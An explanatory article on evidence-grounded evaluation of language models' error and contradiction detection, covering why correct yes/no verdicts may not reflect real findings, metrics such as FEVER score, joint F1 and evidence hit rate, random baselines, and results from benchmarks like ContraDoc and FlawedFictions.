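# Evidence-grounded evaluation: why a correct yes/no answer does not show that a model has found the problem

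## What a yes/no answer leaves out

Evidence-grounded evaluation tests how well language models detect errors in text. The model reads a document and answers whether it contains a certain kind of error, such as a contradiction in a story or a false step in a proof. It must also show where the error is, and the score depends on both. Many tests ask only for a yes or no. Researchers study error detection in clinical notes, encyclopedia articles and the written reasoning of other AI systems, and in all of these somebody has to act on the answer.

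Take a short text, invented for the purpose:

1. The Harrow Rock lighthouse stands two miles from the shore.
2. Edda Marsh became its keeper in 1911 and lived there alone.
3. A supply boat called on the first Monday of the month, weather permitting.
4. Marsh had never learned to swim.
5. In the winter of 1913 storms kept the boat away for nine weeks.
6. She finished her flour and lived on fish.
7. One calm morning in February she saw an empty dinghy drifting past, dived in and swam out to fetch it.
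8. She rowed it to the mainland and came back with bread.

Sentences 4 and 7 conflict because a woman who cannot swim goes swimming. Suppose three models are asked whether the text contradicts itself, and all three answer "yes". The first gives no evidence. The second cites sentences 3 and 5 on the grounds that a monthly boat cannot stay away for nine weeks, but sentence 3 allows for delays caused by weather. The third cites sentences 4 and 7 and correctly explains the conflict. A yes/no test gives all three full marks, although only the third has shown that it found the contradiction.

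The "yes" or "no" is the model's *verdict*. The sentences it cites in support are its *evidence*, and naming the place where the problem lies is *localization*. A *finding* is a correct verdict plus the right location and, where the test asks for one, a correct account of the conflict. The model that cited 4 and 7 has a finding, but the one that cited 3 and 5 does not. Nobody can tell whether the model that answered only "yes" has one.

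A bare "yes" also forces the reader to go through the whole text again to learn what is wrong with it. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for scoring evidence in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, arguing that a checker with perfect verdicts but no relevant evidence leaves the user unable to verify anything. The experiments in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) suggest that a model can recognize that a set of claims is inconsistent and still, when repairing it, remove claims that had no part in the conflict.

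### From one text to a score

A test needs many texts and an answer key. A text is *flawed* if it contains the problem according to the key, and *clean* otherwise. The lighthouse story is flawed, but it would be clean if sentence 4 were "Marsh had learned to swim as a girl."

Suppose a model answers "yes" to both versions. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of flawed texts that the model calls flawed, here 1 out of 1. *Specificity* is the share of clean texts that it calls clean, here 0 out of 1. *Precision* is the share of its "yes" answers that fall on flawed texts, here 1 out of 2. *F1* combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), here 2/3. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.5, which is what chance would give.

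This model has a *response bias*, a tendency to give the same verdict whatever the text says. It still gets a respectable-looking F1 of 2/3. Zhang and Beheshti (2026) point out in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* that any model that always answers "error" gets this score when half the texts are flawed.

### How a correct "yes" can arise without a finding

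The simplest way is a guess. A coin flip gives the right verdict on half of all flawed texts.

A model that tends to answer "yes, there is an error" will score well on flawed texts, and real models can be strongly biased this way. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gave eight models 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions and asked whether each contained an error. One model, deepseek-v4flash, flagged 94.5% of the solutions. Its sensitivity of 0.972 could top a ranking by recall, but its specificity was only 0.078. Zhang and Beheshti report a similar result for Gemma 3-4B, a small open model, on clinical notes, with 94.2% sensitivity and 7.2% specificity.

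Models can also be biased towards "no", and the bias changes with the wording. In Zhang and Beheshti's experiments, seven of fifteen models leaned towards "error" on at least one dataset under a neutral prompt, but towards "no error" when the prompt told them to prefer "no error" if in doubt. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) rephrased two-label questions about legal texts as yes/no questions. In English, all five models then chose the label corresponding to "no" 31% to 203% more often. Braun interprets this as a bias towards the word "no" itself, but his counts for the wording "do you disagree" fit that less well, because the models answered "no" less often than their choices under neutral wording implied. The safer conclusion is that the form of the question shifts the verdict on the same text.

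A surface cue is harder to spot because it produces different verdicts for flawed and clean texts. People who plant errors tend to leave traces. The best-known case comes from natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or leaves the matter open. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence got a large share of the labels right, partly because people who had to write a contradiction often just added a "not".

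This problem is worse when a language model writes the sentences. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had three models write such sentences from the same instructions the human writers had received. Classifiers that saw only the second sentence reached 86–96% accuracy on the model-written data, compared with 72% on the human-written set. "Not", "no" and "sleeping" were among the words that signalled a contradiction. In the lighthouse story, the "never" in sentence 4 could be a similar signal, and a model that reacted to it would answer "yes" without checking sentence 7.

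Those classifiers had trained on data of the same kind, so their accuracy shows that the cues exist, but not that every language model uses them. Test makers still run into the problem, though. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) tested whether a model can check a radiologist's report against scores computed from the X-ray image. In an early version, they inserted errors into the reports. A model that received only the report did well, so doing well could not show that a model had compared the report with the image scores. They rebuilt the test so that every report appears once with image scores that match it and once with image scores that do not.

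A model can also answer yes because of a problem it has imagined. The model that cited the late supply boat saw a contradiction where there was none, in a text that happened to contain a real one. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) reports similar misreadings by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, when they looked for plot holes in short stories. The models mistook a bluffing character for an inconsistent one and treated magic in fairy tales as a lapse of logic. In one story a character vows not to try any suit more than once and then tries on several suits, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported as a contradiction. Yes/no scoring marks an answer based on such a misreading as wrong only when the story has no flaw, so the same mistake counts as a correct answer when the story has one.

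*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar benchmark, includes an easy way to check whether a model found the real error in its instructions to people who submit test sentences. They correct that error and run the model again. If the model still reports an error, there is reason to doubt that it ever reacted to the real one.

### A correct "no" has nothing to cite

"Yes" means that at least one pair of sentences conflicts, and "no" means that none does. A reader can check a "yes" in a few seconds by reading the two cited sentences, but has to redo the whole task to check a "no". The lighthouse story has 28 pairs of sentences to compare, and a text of 38 sentences has 703. The reader also has to look for contradictions that only appear when three sentences are combined.

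For this reason, tests of this kind usually ask for evidence only after a "yes". Tan and colleagues define the task as giving a verdict and, if the verdict is "yes", a set of inconsistent sentences. A correct "no" then gets full credit whether the model read the text carefully or not at all. In Ahuja and colleagues' test, half of the stories have no error, and the stricter measure counts a "yes" on a flawed story only if the model also cites the right sentences. A program that always answers "no error" scores 0.50 on this measure, while Llama-3.3-70B, which did read the stories and got 57% of the verdicts right, scored 0.38.

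### Thirty findings in sixty-five correct answers

Suppose a test has 100 flawed and 100 clean texts. A model finds the contradiction in 30 of the flawed ones. In the other 170 texts it finds nothing and answers by coin flip. The coin flips produce 35 correct "yes" answers on the remaining 70 flawed texts and 50 false alarms on the clean ones. The model then has 65 correct "yes" answers and 50 correct "no" answers, for a sensitivity of 0.65, a specificity of 0.50 and an accuracy of 57.5%, but it found the contradiction in only 30 of the 65 texts it correctly flagged.

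A model that has found nothing may not guess "yes" exactly half the time. The table varies only how often it does so and keeps the 30 findings fixed.

| "Yes" rate when nothing is found | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Findings among correct "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.635 | 30 of 37 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.575 | 30 of 65 |
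| 90% | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.515 | 30 of 93 |

All three models have found the same 30 contradictions, but F1 ranks the one that flags notes most readily first, and balanced accuracy ranks it last. In tests of 60 combinations of model and dataset, Zhang and Beheshti also found that F1 rose with the share of notes that a model flagged (a correlation of +0.85).

One might hope to subtract the guessing. Let *f* be the share of flawed texts in which the model finds the problem, and *g* the rate at which it answers "yes" when it has found nothing. Then

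sensitivity = *f* + (1 − *f*)*g*  and  specificity = 1 − *g*,

and solving for *f* gives

*f* = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) / specificity.

With 0.65 and 0.50 this gives 0.30, which is correct, and it gives the correct answer for the other two rows as well. But the formula assumes that *g* is the same on flawed texts as on clean ones, and a surface cue can make that assumption false. Suppose a model never finds a contradiction, but flags texts containing a telltale word that occurs in 30 of the flawed texts, and flips a fair coin for the rest. It also flags 65 flawed texts and 50 clean ones, so the formula gives 30 findings even though the model made none. No calculation based on the verdicts can distinguish this model from the one that found 30 contradictions.

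Asking for the two sentences that create the problem can show whether a model has found it. In an eight-sentence text, a random pair is right once in 28 tries, so the 35 lucky "yes" answers would yield about one correct pair. A model that relies on a cue would do even worse, though how much worse depends on which answers the key accepts. The cue is often in the planted sentence, so a test that accepts that sentence alone as sufficient evidence may still give credit for spotting the cue.

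Measured results look much like the invented ones. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models no reference answer, the models on average flagged 62% of the solutions that contained an error and named the correct first false step in 26%. So they named the right step in roughly four in ten of the solutions they correctly flagged. This count is strict, because naming a step one away from the right one counts as a miss.

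### Where the demand for evidence came from

The first test of whether a model can spot a self-contradictory Wikipedia article was a yes/no test. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *WikiContradiction*, built it from articles that Wikipedia's editors had labelled "Self-contradictory". They searched the revision histories up to March 2020 and found 2,321 articles that had carried the label. Editors had later removed it from 1,105 of these, presumably because somebody had fixed the problem. The labelled version of each article became a flawed text and the later version a clean one. One article said its subject, a record producer, was born in both Lakewood and Renton, Washington.

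The label marks an article or a section but doesn't identify the conflicting sentences, and Hsu and colleagues scored only the verdicts. Their system did use sentence-level evidence internally, though. It estimated how likely the sentences in each pair within a paragraph were to contradict each other, and based its verdict on the ten highest-scoring pairs. Hsu and colleagues examined the top pairs in six articles as case studies. The pairs did conflict in the two articles that the system had correctly called contradictory, which is encouraging but a small sample.

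The system's accuracy was 0.63. A model could reach that score by finding the contradiction in about four out of ten flawed articles and guessing on all the others. It could equally do so without finding any contradictions, if it had learned how articles tend to look before editors tidy them.

Two years later, Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) argued explicitly in *CONTRADOC* that a yes/no task is inadequate, because a model can answer "yes" without being able to locate the contradiction. They planted contradictions in documents, so that they knew where each one was, and asked models to quote their evidence after every "yes". LLaMAv2, an open model, answered "yes" for 95% of the flawed documents but quoted the right evidence in only 14.5% of those cases.

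## How answers that must cite evidence are scored

In the lighthouse story, sentence 4 (Marsh cannot swim) contradicts sentence 7 (she swims). A model that answers "yes" and cites sentences 4 and 7 clearly deserves full marks. The right score is less clear if it cites only sentence 4, or sentences 4, 5 and 7, or the whole story. Researchers score these cases differently, so the same answer can get full marks under one rule and zero under another.

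### A correct label and a complete set of evidence

One influential rule comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a fact-checking dataset of 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. A system labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels it must also return the sentences that justify the label, and the answer counts only if these include at least one complete set of evidence from the key. About one claim in six needs more than one sentence of evidence. To support the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, a system must return one sentence placing the riots in Los Angeles County and another giving the county's rank. Returning only one of them earns no credit. In the lighthouse story, citing 4 and 7 would pass, as would citing 4, 5 and 7, but citing 4 alone would fail.

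Thorne and colleagues' baseline system gave the right label for 50.91% of the test claims. When the evidence also had to be right, its score fell to 31.87%. The three labels were equally common in the test, and "not enough info" requires no evidence. A program that gave this label to every claim would therefore have scored 33.3%, slightly more than the baseline.

Something similar happened in a competition the same year. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) ranked 23 teams by the same rule, now called the "FEVER score". One team found almost none of the required evidence (0.01% recall) and got a third of the labels right, yet its score of 30.20% beat the organisers' baseline. The baseline scored 27.45%, although it got 48.84% of the labels right and found complete evidence for almost half of the claims that needed it. The winning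 system did well on both labels and evidence, with 68.21% of labels right and a FEVER score of 64.21%.

The rule also does not deduct points for extra sentences. The second-place team had an evidence precision of 22.16%, so most of the sentences it returned were not in the answer key.

### Multiplying the answer by the evidence

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, wanted a score that would give partial credit and still fall if either half of the response was poor. They collected about 113,000 questions that mostly require information from two Wikipedia articles. A system returns a short answer along with its "supporting facts", the sentences that lead to the answer. For each question, the scorer computes precision and recall for the words of the answer and for the cited sentences, and multiplies them:

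joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision

joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall

Joint F1 combines these two in the usual way.

Suppose the question is who swam out to the dinghy. The answer key lists "Edda Marsh" as the answer and sentences 2 and 7 as the evidence, since only sentence 2 gives her full name. A model answers "Marsh" and cites sentences 2, 7 and 8. The model's answer has precision 1 and recall 1/2, and its evidence has precision 2/3 and recall 1. Joint precision is then 2/3, joint recall is 1/2 and joint F1 is 0.57.

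A later paper, *Compiled Memory* (2026), which tests a way of improving the instructions given to language models, instead multiplies the answer's F1 by the evidence's F1. That would give 0.53 here, so scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable. Either version can reveal a problem that scoring the answers alone would miss. For example, with an early version of the *Compiled Memory* method, GPT-4o's answers improved while its choice of supporting facts got worse.

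Yang and colleagues also report a joint exact match, the strictest rule in this section, which is 1 only if the answer and the set of cited sentences both match the key exactly. Their baseline got the answer right for 45.46% of the test questions and the set of sentences right for 22.24%, but got both right for only 12.04%. If the two were independent, the expected figure would be about 10.1%, so this system was only slightly more likely to have the right sentences when it had the right answer.

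Exact match may be too strict, though. When Yang and colleagues scored the question writers' responses against other people's, the writers reached a joint F1 of 82.55% but a joint exact match of only 52.30%. People agreed less about the supporting facts than about the answers.

Joint F1 can reward evidence that is useless to the reader, as Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) point out in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*. Suppose a model correctly answers "Edda Marsh" but cites sentences 7 and 8. Only one of them is among the key's two sentences, so joint F1 is 0.5. But neither cited sentence contains the name "Edda Marsh", so a reader who looks them up cannot confirm the answer. In one of the models they examined, the answer lay outside the cited sentences in 11.55% of cases. They propose counting such cases directly, which needs no answer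 key.

### Hits, precision and recall

In a contradiction test the answer is only "yes" or "no", so nearly all the detail is in the evidence. Tan and colleagues define three measures for it. For a flawed document, let *K* be the set of sentences in the key and *C* the set of sentences that the model cites. Then

evidence hit = 1 if *C* contains all of *K*, and 0 otherwise

evidence precision = (number of sentences in both *K* and *C*) / (number in *C*)

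evidence recall = (number of sentences in both *K* and *C*) / (number in *K*)

A model that answers "no" cites nothing and gets 0 on all three. The table shows these scores for the lighthouse story, with HotpotQA's exact match on the evidence for comparison.

| Response | Recall | Hit | Precision | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", citing 4 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Yes", citing 4, 5 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
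| "Yes", citing 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Yes", citing all eight | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "Yes", citing 3 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "No" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues warn that a model can game these measures if a test reports only one of them. Citing every sentence in the document guarantees a hit and perfect recall, while citing a single safe sentence gives perfect precision. Their own method also trades precision for hits, though less severely. After each "yes", they deleted the cited sentences and asked the model again, until it answered "no", and then pooled everything it had cited. On the documents that GPT-4o correctly flagged, its hit rate rose from 0.703 to 0.831, while its precision fell from 0.349 to 0.266.

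Those precision figures understate how well the models did. The documents came from ContraDoc, a test by Li and colleagues whose answer key contains only the planted sentence. They chose this because removing the planted sentence removes the contradiction, while that sentence may contradict several others. A model that correctly cites both sides of a conflict therefore has a precision of 0.5, which is the practical ceiling for most of these documents.

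When the key has only one sentence, hit and recall are also the same. To separate them, Tan and colleagues joined flawed documents in pairs, so that each new document had two planted sentences. Recall gives half credit for finding one of the two errors, while the hit rate gives none. In one experiment, they asked GPT-4o several times and pooled its evidence. On the documents it correctly flagged, its recall was 0.448 but its hit rate was only 0.052. It follows that GPT-4o cited both planted sentences in about 5% of these documents and exactly one in about 79%.

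### All flawed documents, or only those the model flagged

Each measure needs an average over documents, and there are two natural ways to take it. Tan and colleagues report the hit rate over all flawed documents and also the hit rate "when correct", which covers only the flawed documents that the model called flawed. A simple identity links the two:

overall hit rate = sensitivity × hit rate when correct

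To see why, start with the overall rate, which is the number of hits divided by the number of flawed documents. A flawed document that the model called clean cannot contribute a hit, because the model cited nothing. All the hits therefore lie among the documents it correctly flagged. Now multiply and divide by the number of those documents:

hits / flawed = (correctly flagged / flawed) × (hits / correctly flagged)

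The first factor is sensitivity and the second is the hit rate when correct. The same steps work for precision and recall.

We can apply the identity to the three invented models from the previous section. Each found the contradiction in 30 of 100 flawed texts, but they differed in how often they guessed "yes" on the rest. We assume that a guess never cites the right sentences.

| "Yes" rate when nothing is found | Sensitivity | Hit rate when correct | Overall hit rate |
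|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The overall rate reflects the 30 findings in every row. The rate when correct depends heavily on how readily the model guesses, and a model could reach 100% by flagging only the most obvious contradiction in the test. Users can use this rate to judge how far to trust the evidence behind a correct alarm, but it is misleading on its own as a measure of how many errors a model can find.

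The literature does not name these two rates consistently. Li and colleagues use "evidence hit rate" in two tasks. In the first, they tell the model that the document contains a contradiction and ask for the five sentences most likely to contain it, so the rate covers all flawed documents. In the second, the model first judges the document and then quotes evidence. Here "evidence hit rate" means what Tan and colleagues call the rate when correct, and Li and colleagues call the overall rate "R-acc(pos)". The two rates can differ greatly. On this task, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 both had an evidence hit rate of 41.0%, but GPT-3.5 had flagged about 41% of the flawed documents and PaLM 2 about 82%, so their overall rates were 16.8% and 33.7%.

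### Giving credit for a correct "no"

None of these measures includes clean documents, so a model that raises a false alarm on every clean text can still have a high overall hit rate. Ahuja and colleagues score their plot-hole test with a single metric that covers both clean and flawed stories, the "Continuity Error Evaluation Full metric" (CEEval-Full). The model has to name the sentences that contain the error and, separately, the sentences that the error contradicts. On a clean story, it gets 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes". On a flawed story, it gets 1 if it answers "yes" and each of its two lists includes at least one sentence from the matching list in the answer key, and 0 otherwise.

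This rule is less strict than Tan and colleagues' hit, because it requires only one correct sentence per side. The two rules give the same result in the lighthouse story, where each side has only one sentence.

Half of the stories are clean, so CEEval-Full is the average of specificity and the overall hit rate. For the three invented models, this gives 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20. The program that always answers "no error" scores 0.50, so it would rank above the last two models, although each found 30 contradictions. A low CEEval-Full can therefore mean that a model finds few contradictions, or that it finds a fair number but also raises many false alarms. Publishing specificity and the hit rate separately would show which is the case.

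Even without them, a reader can subtract CEEval-Full from plain accuracy to get the share of all stories on which the model correctly answered "yes" but did not name the right sentences. For Llama-3.3-70B, this share is 0.57 − 0.38 = 0.19. Since half the stories are flawed, the model gave a correct "yes" without the right evidence on about 38% of the flawed ones.

The definition does not penalize long lists, so a model that put every sentence into both lists would raise its CEEval-Full score to its plain accuracy.

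### Spans, descriptions and a judge

Sentences can be too coarse a unit of evidence, because the conflict in a financial report may lie between one figure in a paragraph and one cell in a table. For the FIND benchmark, described in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026), financial experts planted one inconsistency in each of 500 long documents. In one document, a year's free cash is $32,813,163 in the text and $38,813,163 in the table. The model has to return the conflicting passages, or "spans", and describe what is wrong with them. Three scores compare its response with the answer key.

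The evidence score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the model's spans overlap with the key's. The spans are paired, and overlap is measured by the longest run of characters that two spans share. For the description score, a neural network called BLEURT rates how closely the model's description matches the expert's in meaning. For the task score, GPT-4.1 serves as an LLM judge, a language model that checks whether another model's answer matches the key. It receives the document, the planted inconsistency and the model's answer, and returns 0 or 1.

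Lovering and colleagues checked the judge against people on 200 responses and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.96. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so this judge was a close substitute for a human grader on these documents.

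The three scores can differ a lot for the same responses. GPT-5 averaged 33 out of 100 on evidence and 45 on description, but 64 on the judge's score. Part of the reason is that where a span starts and ends is subjective. Lovering and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the scores are always positive and that Table 2 shows it, which one annotator might mark as a single span and another as two. A model can therefore identify the right conflict but lose evidence points because it divided the passage differently from the annotator.

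The description score separates models poorly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 3 27B both averaged 37 on it, though the judge accepted 6% of gpt-oss-120b's responses and 23% of Gemma's. gpt-oss-120b scored higher on evidence, 13 to 7. The three measures gave similar rankings across all eleven models, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.92, so the choice of measure matters most when comparing weak models or quoting an absolute level.

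FIND also lets a model report any number of inconsistencies and scores only the best match. Real documents contain errors that nobody planted, so a model restricted to one answer might report a genuine error that is missing from the answer key. But a longer list can't lower the score, and Lovering and colleagues note that a model trained on this score might learn to list too much.

### When a quotation counts as a match

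If a test numbers the sentences or steps, the scorer only has to compare numbers. Many tests ask for quotations instead, and models do not always copy exactly, so requiring identical text is risky. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revision of a test of questions about long documents, reports that the original scorer compared short answers with the key as strings and marked "1358000" wrong because the key had "1,358,000". The same can happen to a quotation with a missing comma or a straight quotation mark in place of a curly one.

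Looser scoring rules accept other answers. For example, if the key is sentence 4, "Marsh had never learned to swim", three possible quotations are a correct fragment, a version missing the word "never", and a correct paraphrase.

The table applies three rules. For the first, Tan and colleagues represent each sentence by its words, give rare words more weight (TF-IDF), and accept a match if the cosine similarity of the two sentences is at least 0.8. For simplicity, the table weights all words equally. The second rule accepts a quotation that covers at least 60% of the key's words. The third column gives the length of the longest run of characters shared with the key, as a fraction of the key's 31 characters. FIND's evidence score is mainly based on this measure.

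| Quotation | Cosine similarity | Words covered | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never learned to swim" | 0.82 (accept) | 67% (accept) | 68% |
| "Marsh had learned to swim" | 0.91 (accept) | 83% (accept) | 52% |
| "She could not swim" | 0.20 (reject) | 17% (reject) | 16% |

A human grader would accept the first and third answers and reject the second. Both word-based rules accept the second, and rate it above the correct fragment, because a single missing word hardly changes the overlap. The longest shared run handles the second answer better because the missing word splits the match in two. All three rules reject the paraphrase. A model could also get 100% word coverage of any key by quoting the entire document.

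The missing "never" matters in tests for contradictions, where a document may contain both a statement and its negation. Li and colleagues made 178 of their 449 flawed documents by inserting a sentence and leaving the original statement in place. They illustrate one type of contradiction with "Zully donated her kidney" and "Zully never donated her kidney". If all words have equal weight, these sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.89. A model that quotes only the original sentence gets credit for finding the planted one unless "never" has more than about one and a half times the weight of the other words.

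Li and colleagues' own rule uses BERTScore, which compares words by numerical representations of their meaning in context. They accept a quotation if its precision or recall against the planted sentence is above 0.98. This threshold is meant to allow small copying errors, but a free paraphrase will usually fall below it. A quotation that runs on into the next sentence can still pass, because the extra words lower only its precision and high recall is enough.

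*MedHal-Loc* (2026), a benchmark for tools that locate false statements in medical answers, uses one of the more lenient scoring rules. A passage counts as overlapping the error if the two share at least one content word of four or more letters. Under this rule, sentence 2 of the lighthouse story would match sentence 4 because both contain "Marsh".

Some benchmarks combine scoring rules. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, counts the word additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the quotation into the key. It also asks a language model whether the two match, to catch matches that the count misses. When compared on 190 cases, the two methods agreed in 167 (88%).

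### What guessing earns

A localization score means little without knowing what a model would score by citing sentences at random. That baseline depends on how many sentences the model may cite and what the answer key requires. For a 40-sentence text with one conflicting pair, the random baselines are as follows:

| Sentences cited | Chance of including the planted sentence | Chance of including both members of the pair |
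|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.13% (1 in 780) |
| 5 | 12.5% | 1.3% (1 in 78) |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

There are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of sentences, and only one is right. A model that cites two sentences at random is 39 times less likely to be marked correct if the scoring requires the pair than if it requires only the planted sentence.

Li and colleagues put the random hit rate at 16% in their first task, where the model names five sentences. This is higher than the 13% (5/38) expected for a flawed document of average length, 38 sentences, because guesses succeed much more often in short documents, which pulls up the average. In their second task the model may cite two sentences, so chance is two fifths of 16%, or 6.4%. LLaMAv2's hit rate in that task was low, at 14.5%, but still about twice the random rate.

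To compare tests with different chance levels, one can rescale the localization score *L* by the chance level *c*:

skill = (*L* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Skill is 0 at chance, 1 for a perfect score and negative for a model that does worse than chance. The formula has the same form as kappa. It also follows from the previous section's equation for sensitivity, with *L* in place of sensitivity and *c* in place of the guessing rate *g*, so skill estimates the share of documents in which the model really found the error. In the five-sentence task, GPT-4's hit rate of 70.2% gives a skill of 0.65, and LLaMAv2's 20.4% gives 0.05.

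In a small test, even a positive skill may be due to luck. *MedHal-Loc* counts an improvement, which it calls "lift", as significant only if it exceeds two standard errors of the hit rate. With its 295 items and a hit rate of 30%, the lift must exceed about 5 percentage points.

The value of *c* may also be too low, because the figures above assume that a guesser picks every sentence with equal probability. A smarter guesser can do better without understanding the text. *A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences* (2021) reports that 60.0% of the supporting facts in HotpotQA's training questions are the first sentence of a passage, so a program could find these by citing every first sentence, without reading the question. In FIND, the planted evidence lies on average 30% of the way through the document, which favours models that look mainly at the beginning.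 A planted sentence may also be recognisable by its odd style. A better estimate of *c* would come from the best guesser one can build that cannot see the conflict, such as one that reads each sentence in isolation.

### When more than one passage would do

The key may omit valid evidence. Suppose the lighthouse story had a ninth sentence, "To the end of her life she could not swim a stroke." Sentences 7 and 9 would conflict just as clearly as 4 and 7. If the key still listed only 4 and 7, a model that cited 7 and 9 would fail. Adding sentence 9 to the key would not help under Tan and colleagues' definition of a hit, because the model would then have to cite all three sentences.

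FEVER's rule handles this better because the key can list several sets of evidence and any complete one will do, but annotators still have to find them all. Thorne and colleagues found that their annotators had identified 72.36% of the evidence found by experts who had no suggested time limit and searched all of Wikipedia. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert added 34 sentences, most of them about individual films. Thorne and colleagues also examined 961 of their baseline's failures. In 21.85% of these, the system had retrieved valid evidence that was missing from the key. Some of the drop from 50.91% to 31.87% is therefore due to gaps in the key.

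After the competition, organisers and volunteers from the teams judged evidence that the systems had submitted. They looked at 618 claims, found 308 new sets of evidence for claims labelled "supported" or "refuted", and concluded that 87 claims had been wrongly labelled "not enough info". The organisers had chosen claims that many systems got wrong, so these rates would be lower for the dataset as a whole. This process can correct the dataset only with evidence that some system has submitted, so it has to continue as new systems appear.

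It takes less work to use a tolerance window, which accepts any answer within, say, one step of the right one. This suits worked solutions, where an error may spread over two steps and the boundary between them is arbitrary. But it also makes guessing easier. In a ten-step solution, a random guess is exactly right 10% of the time and within one step 28% of the time. In a story, neighbouring sentences can also be about different things. A window of one sentence around sentence 4 would give credit for citing sentences 3 and 5, which are about the supply boat.

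The remaining option is to let a judge decide whether the model has identified the same problem, regardless of which passages it cites. A judge can also give partial credit. In *RPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice faulty premises in requests for recommendations, the judge awards 2 points for identifying the core cause, 1 for a related but incomplete or imprecise explanation, and 0 for an unrelated one. The score is automatically 0 if the model did not notice a problem.

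Judges of this kind still compare the answer with a key. FIND's judge would accept unusual passages as evidence of the planted inconsistency, but it would give no credit for finding a different, genuine inconsistency. Deciding whether an unlisted problem is real is much harder than matching an answer to a key, and Lovering and colleagues left that decision to human experts.

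## Experiments with planted contradictions

Test makers can avoid much of that expert work by planting the errors themselves, because they then know where each one is. This is how Li and colleagues built ContraDoc and Ahuja and colleagues built FlawedFictions, a collection of plot holes. The models in both studies date from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the mismatches between their verdicts and their evidence still matter for interpreting newer results.

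### How the contradictions got into ContraDoc

Li and colleagues started from news reports, Wikipedia articles and stories of up to about 2,200 tokens (word pieces). They had GPT-4 pick several statements in each document and write a contradiction of each. GPT-4 tended to change only a few words, so they also had it reword the contradictions. A program then either inserted the contradiction into the document or replaced the original statement with it.

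An edited document had to pass two automatic checks. Its perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, could rise only slightly. A second model had to classify the new sentence as fitting naturally with the sentences before and after it. Two annotators then read the document with the original statement and the new sentence highlighted, and judged whether it contradicted itself. Li and colleagues reviewed the controversial cases.

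This left 449 flawed documents, 271 with a replaced sentence and 178 with an inserted one. The 442 clean documents include untouched originals and some edited documents in which both annotators saw no contradiction. A model that only detected signs of editing would therefore raise some false alarms.

### What changed when models had to quote evidence

The models were given three tasks. In the first, they answered only "yes" or "no" to whether a document contained a contradiction. In the second, they were told that the document contained one and picked the five sentences most likely to show it. In the third, "judge then find", they answered the same question as in the first and quoted their evidence if they said "yes". The table gives the results. The specificities, and the sensitivities in the third task, were calculated from the published precision, recall and error counts.

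| Model | Yes/no: sensitivity | Yes/no: specificity | Judge then find: sensitivity | Judge then find: specificity | Judge then find: overall hit rate | Top five: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.2% | 100% | 41% | 74% | 16.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | over 99% | 38% | 94% | 35.6% | 70.2% |
| PaLM 2 | 13.4% | 91% | 82% | 24% | 33.7% | 48.2% |
| LLaMAv2 | 38.3% | 63% | 95% | 2% | 13.8% | 20.4% |

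On the plain yes/no task, GPT-4 flagged 36 of the 449 flawed documents, and GPT-3.5 flagged one. But when told that a document contained a contradiction, GPT-4 included the planted sentence among its five suspects 70.2% of the time, compared with 16% for random picks. So neither a low nor a high yes/no score reliably shows whether a model can locate errors.

All four models answered "yes" much more often when asked for evidence. For PaLM 2 and LLaMAv2, this was almost purely a change in response bias, since sensitivity rose by 69 and 57 points while specificity fell by 67 and 60. GPT-4 gained 30 points of sensitivity and lost only about 5 of specificity. It also correctly quoted the planted sentence in 92.7% of the flawed documents it flagged, compared with 41.0% for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. The task asked for the verdict before the quotation, so GPT-4 benefited from the request without writing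 out the evidence first.

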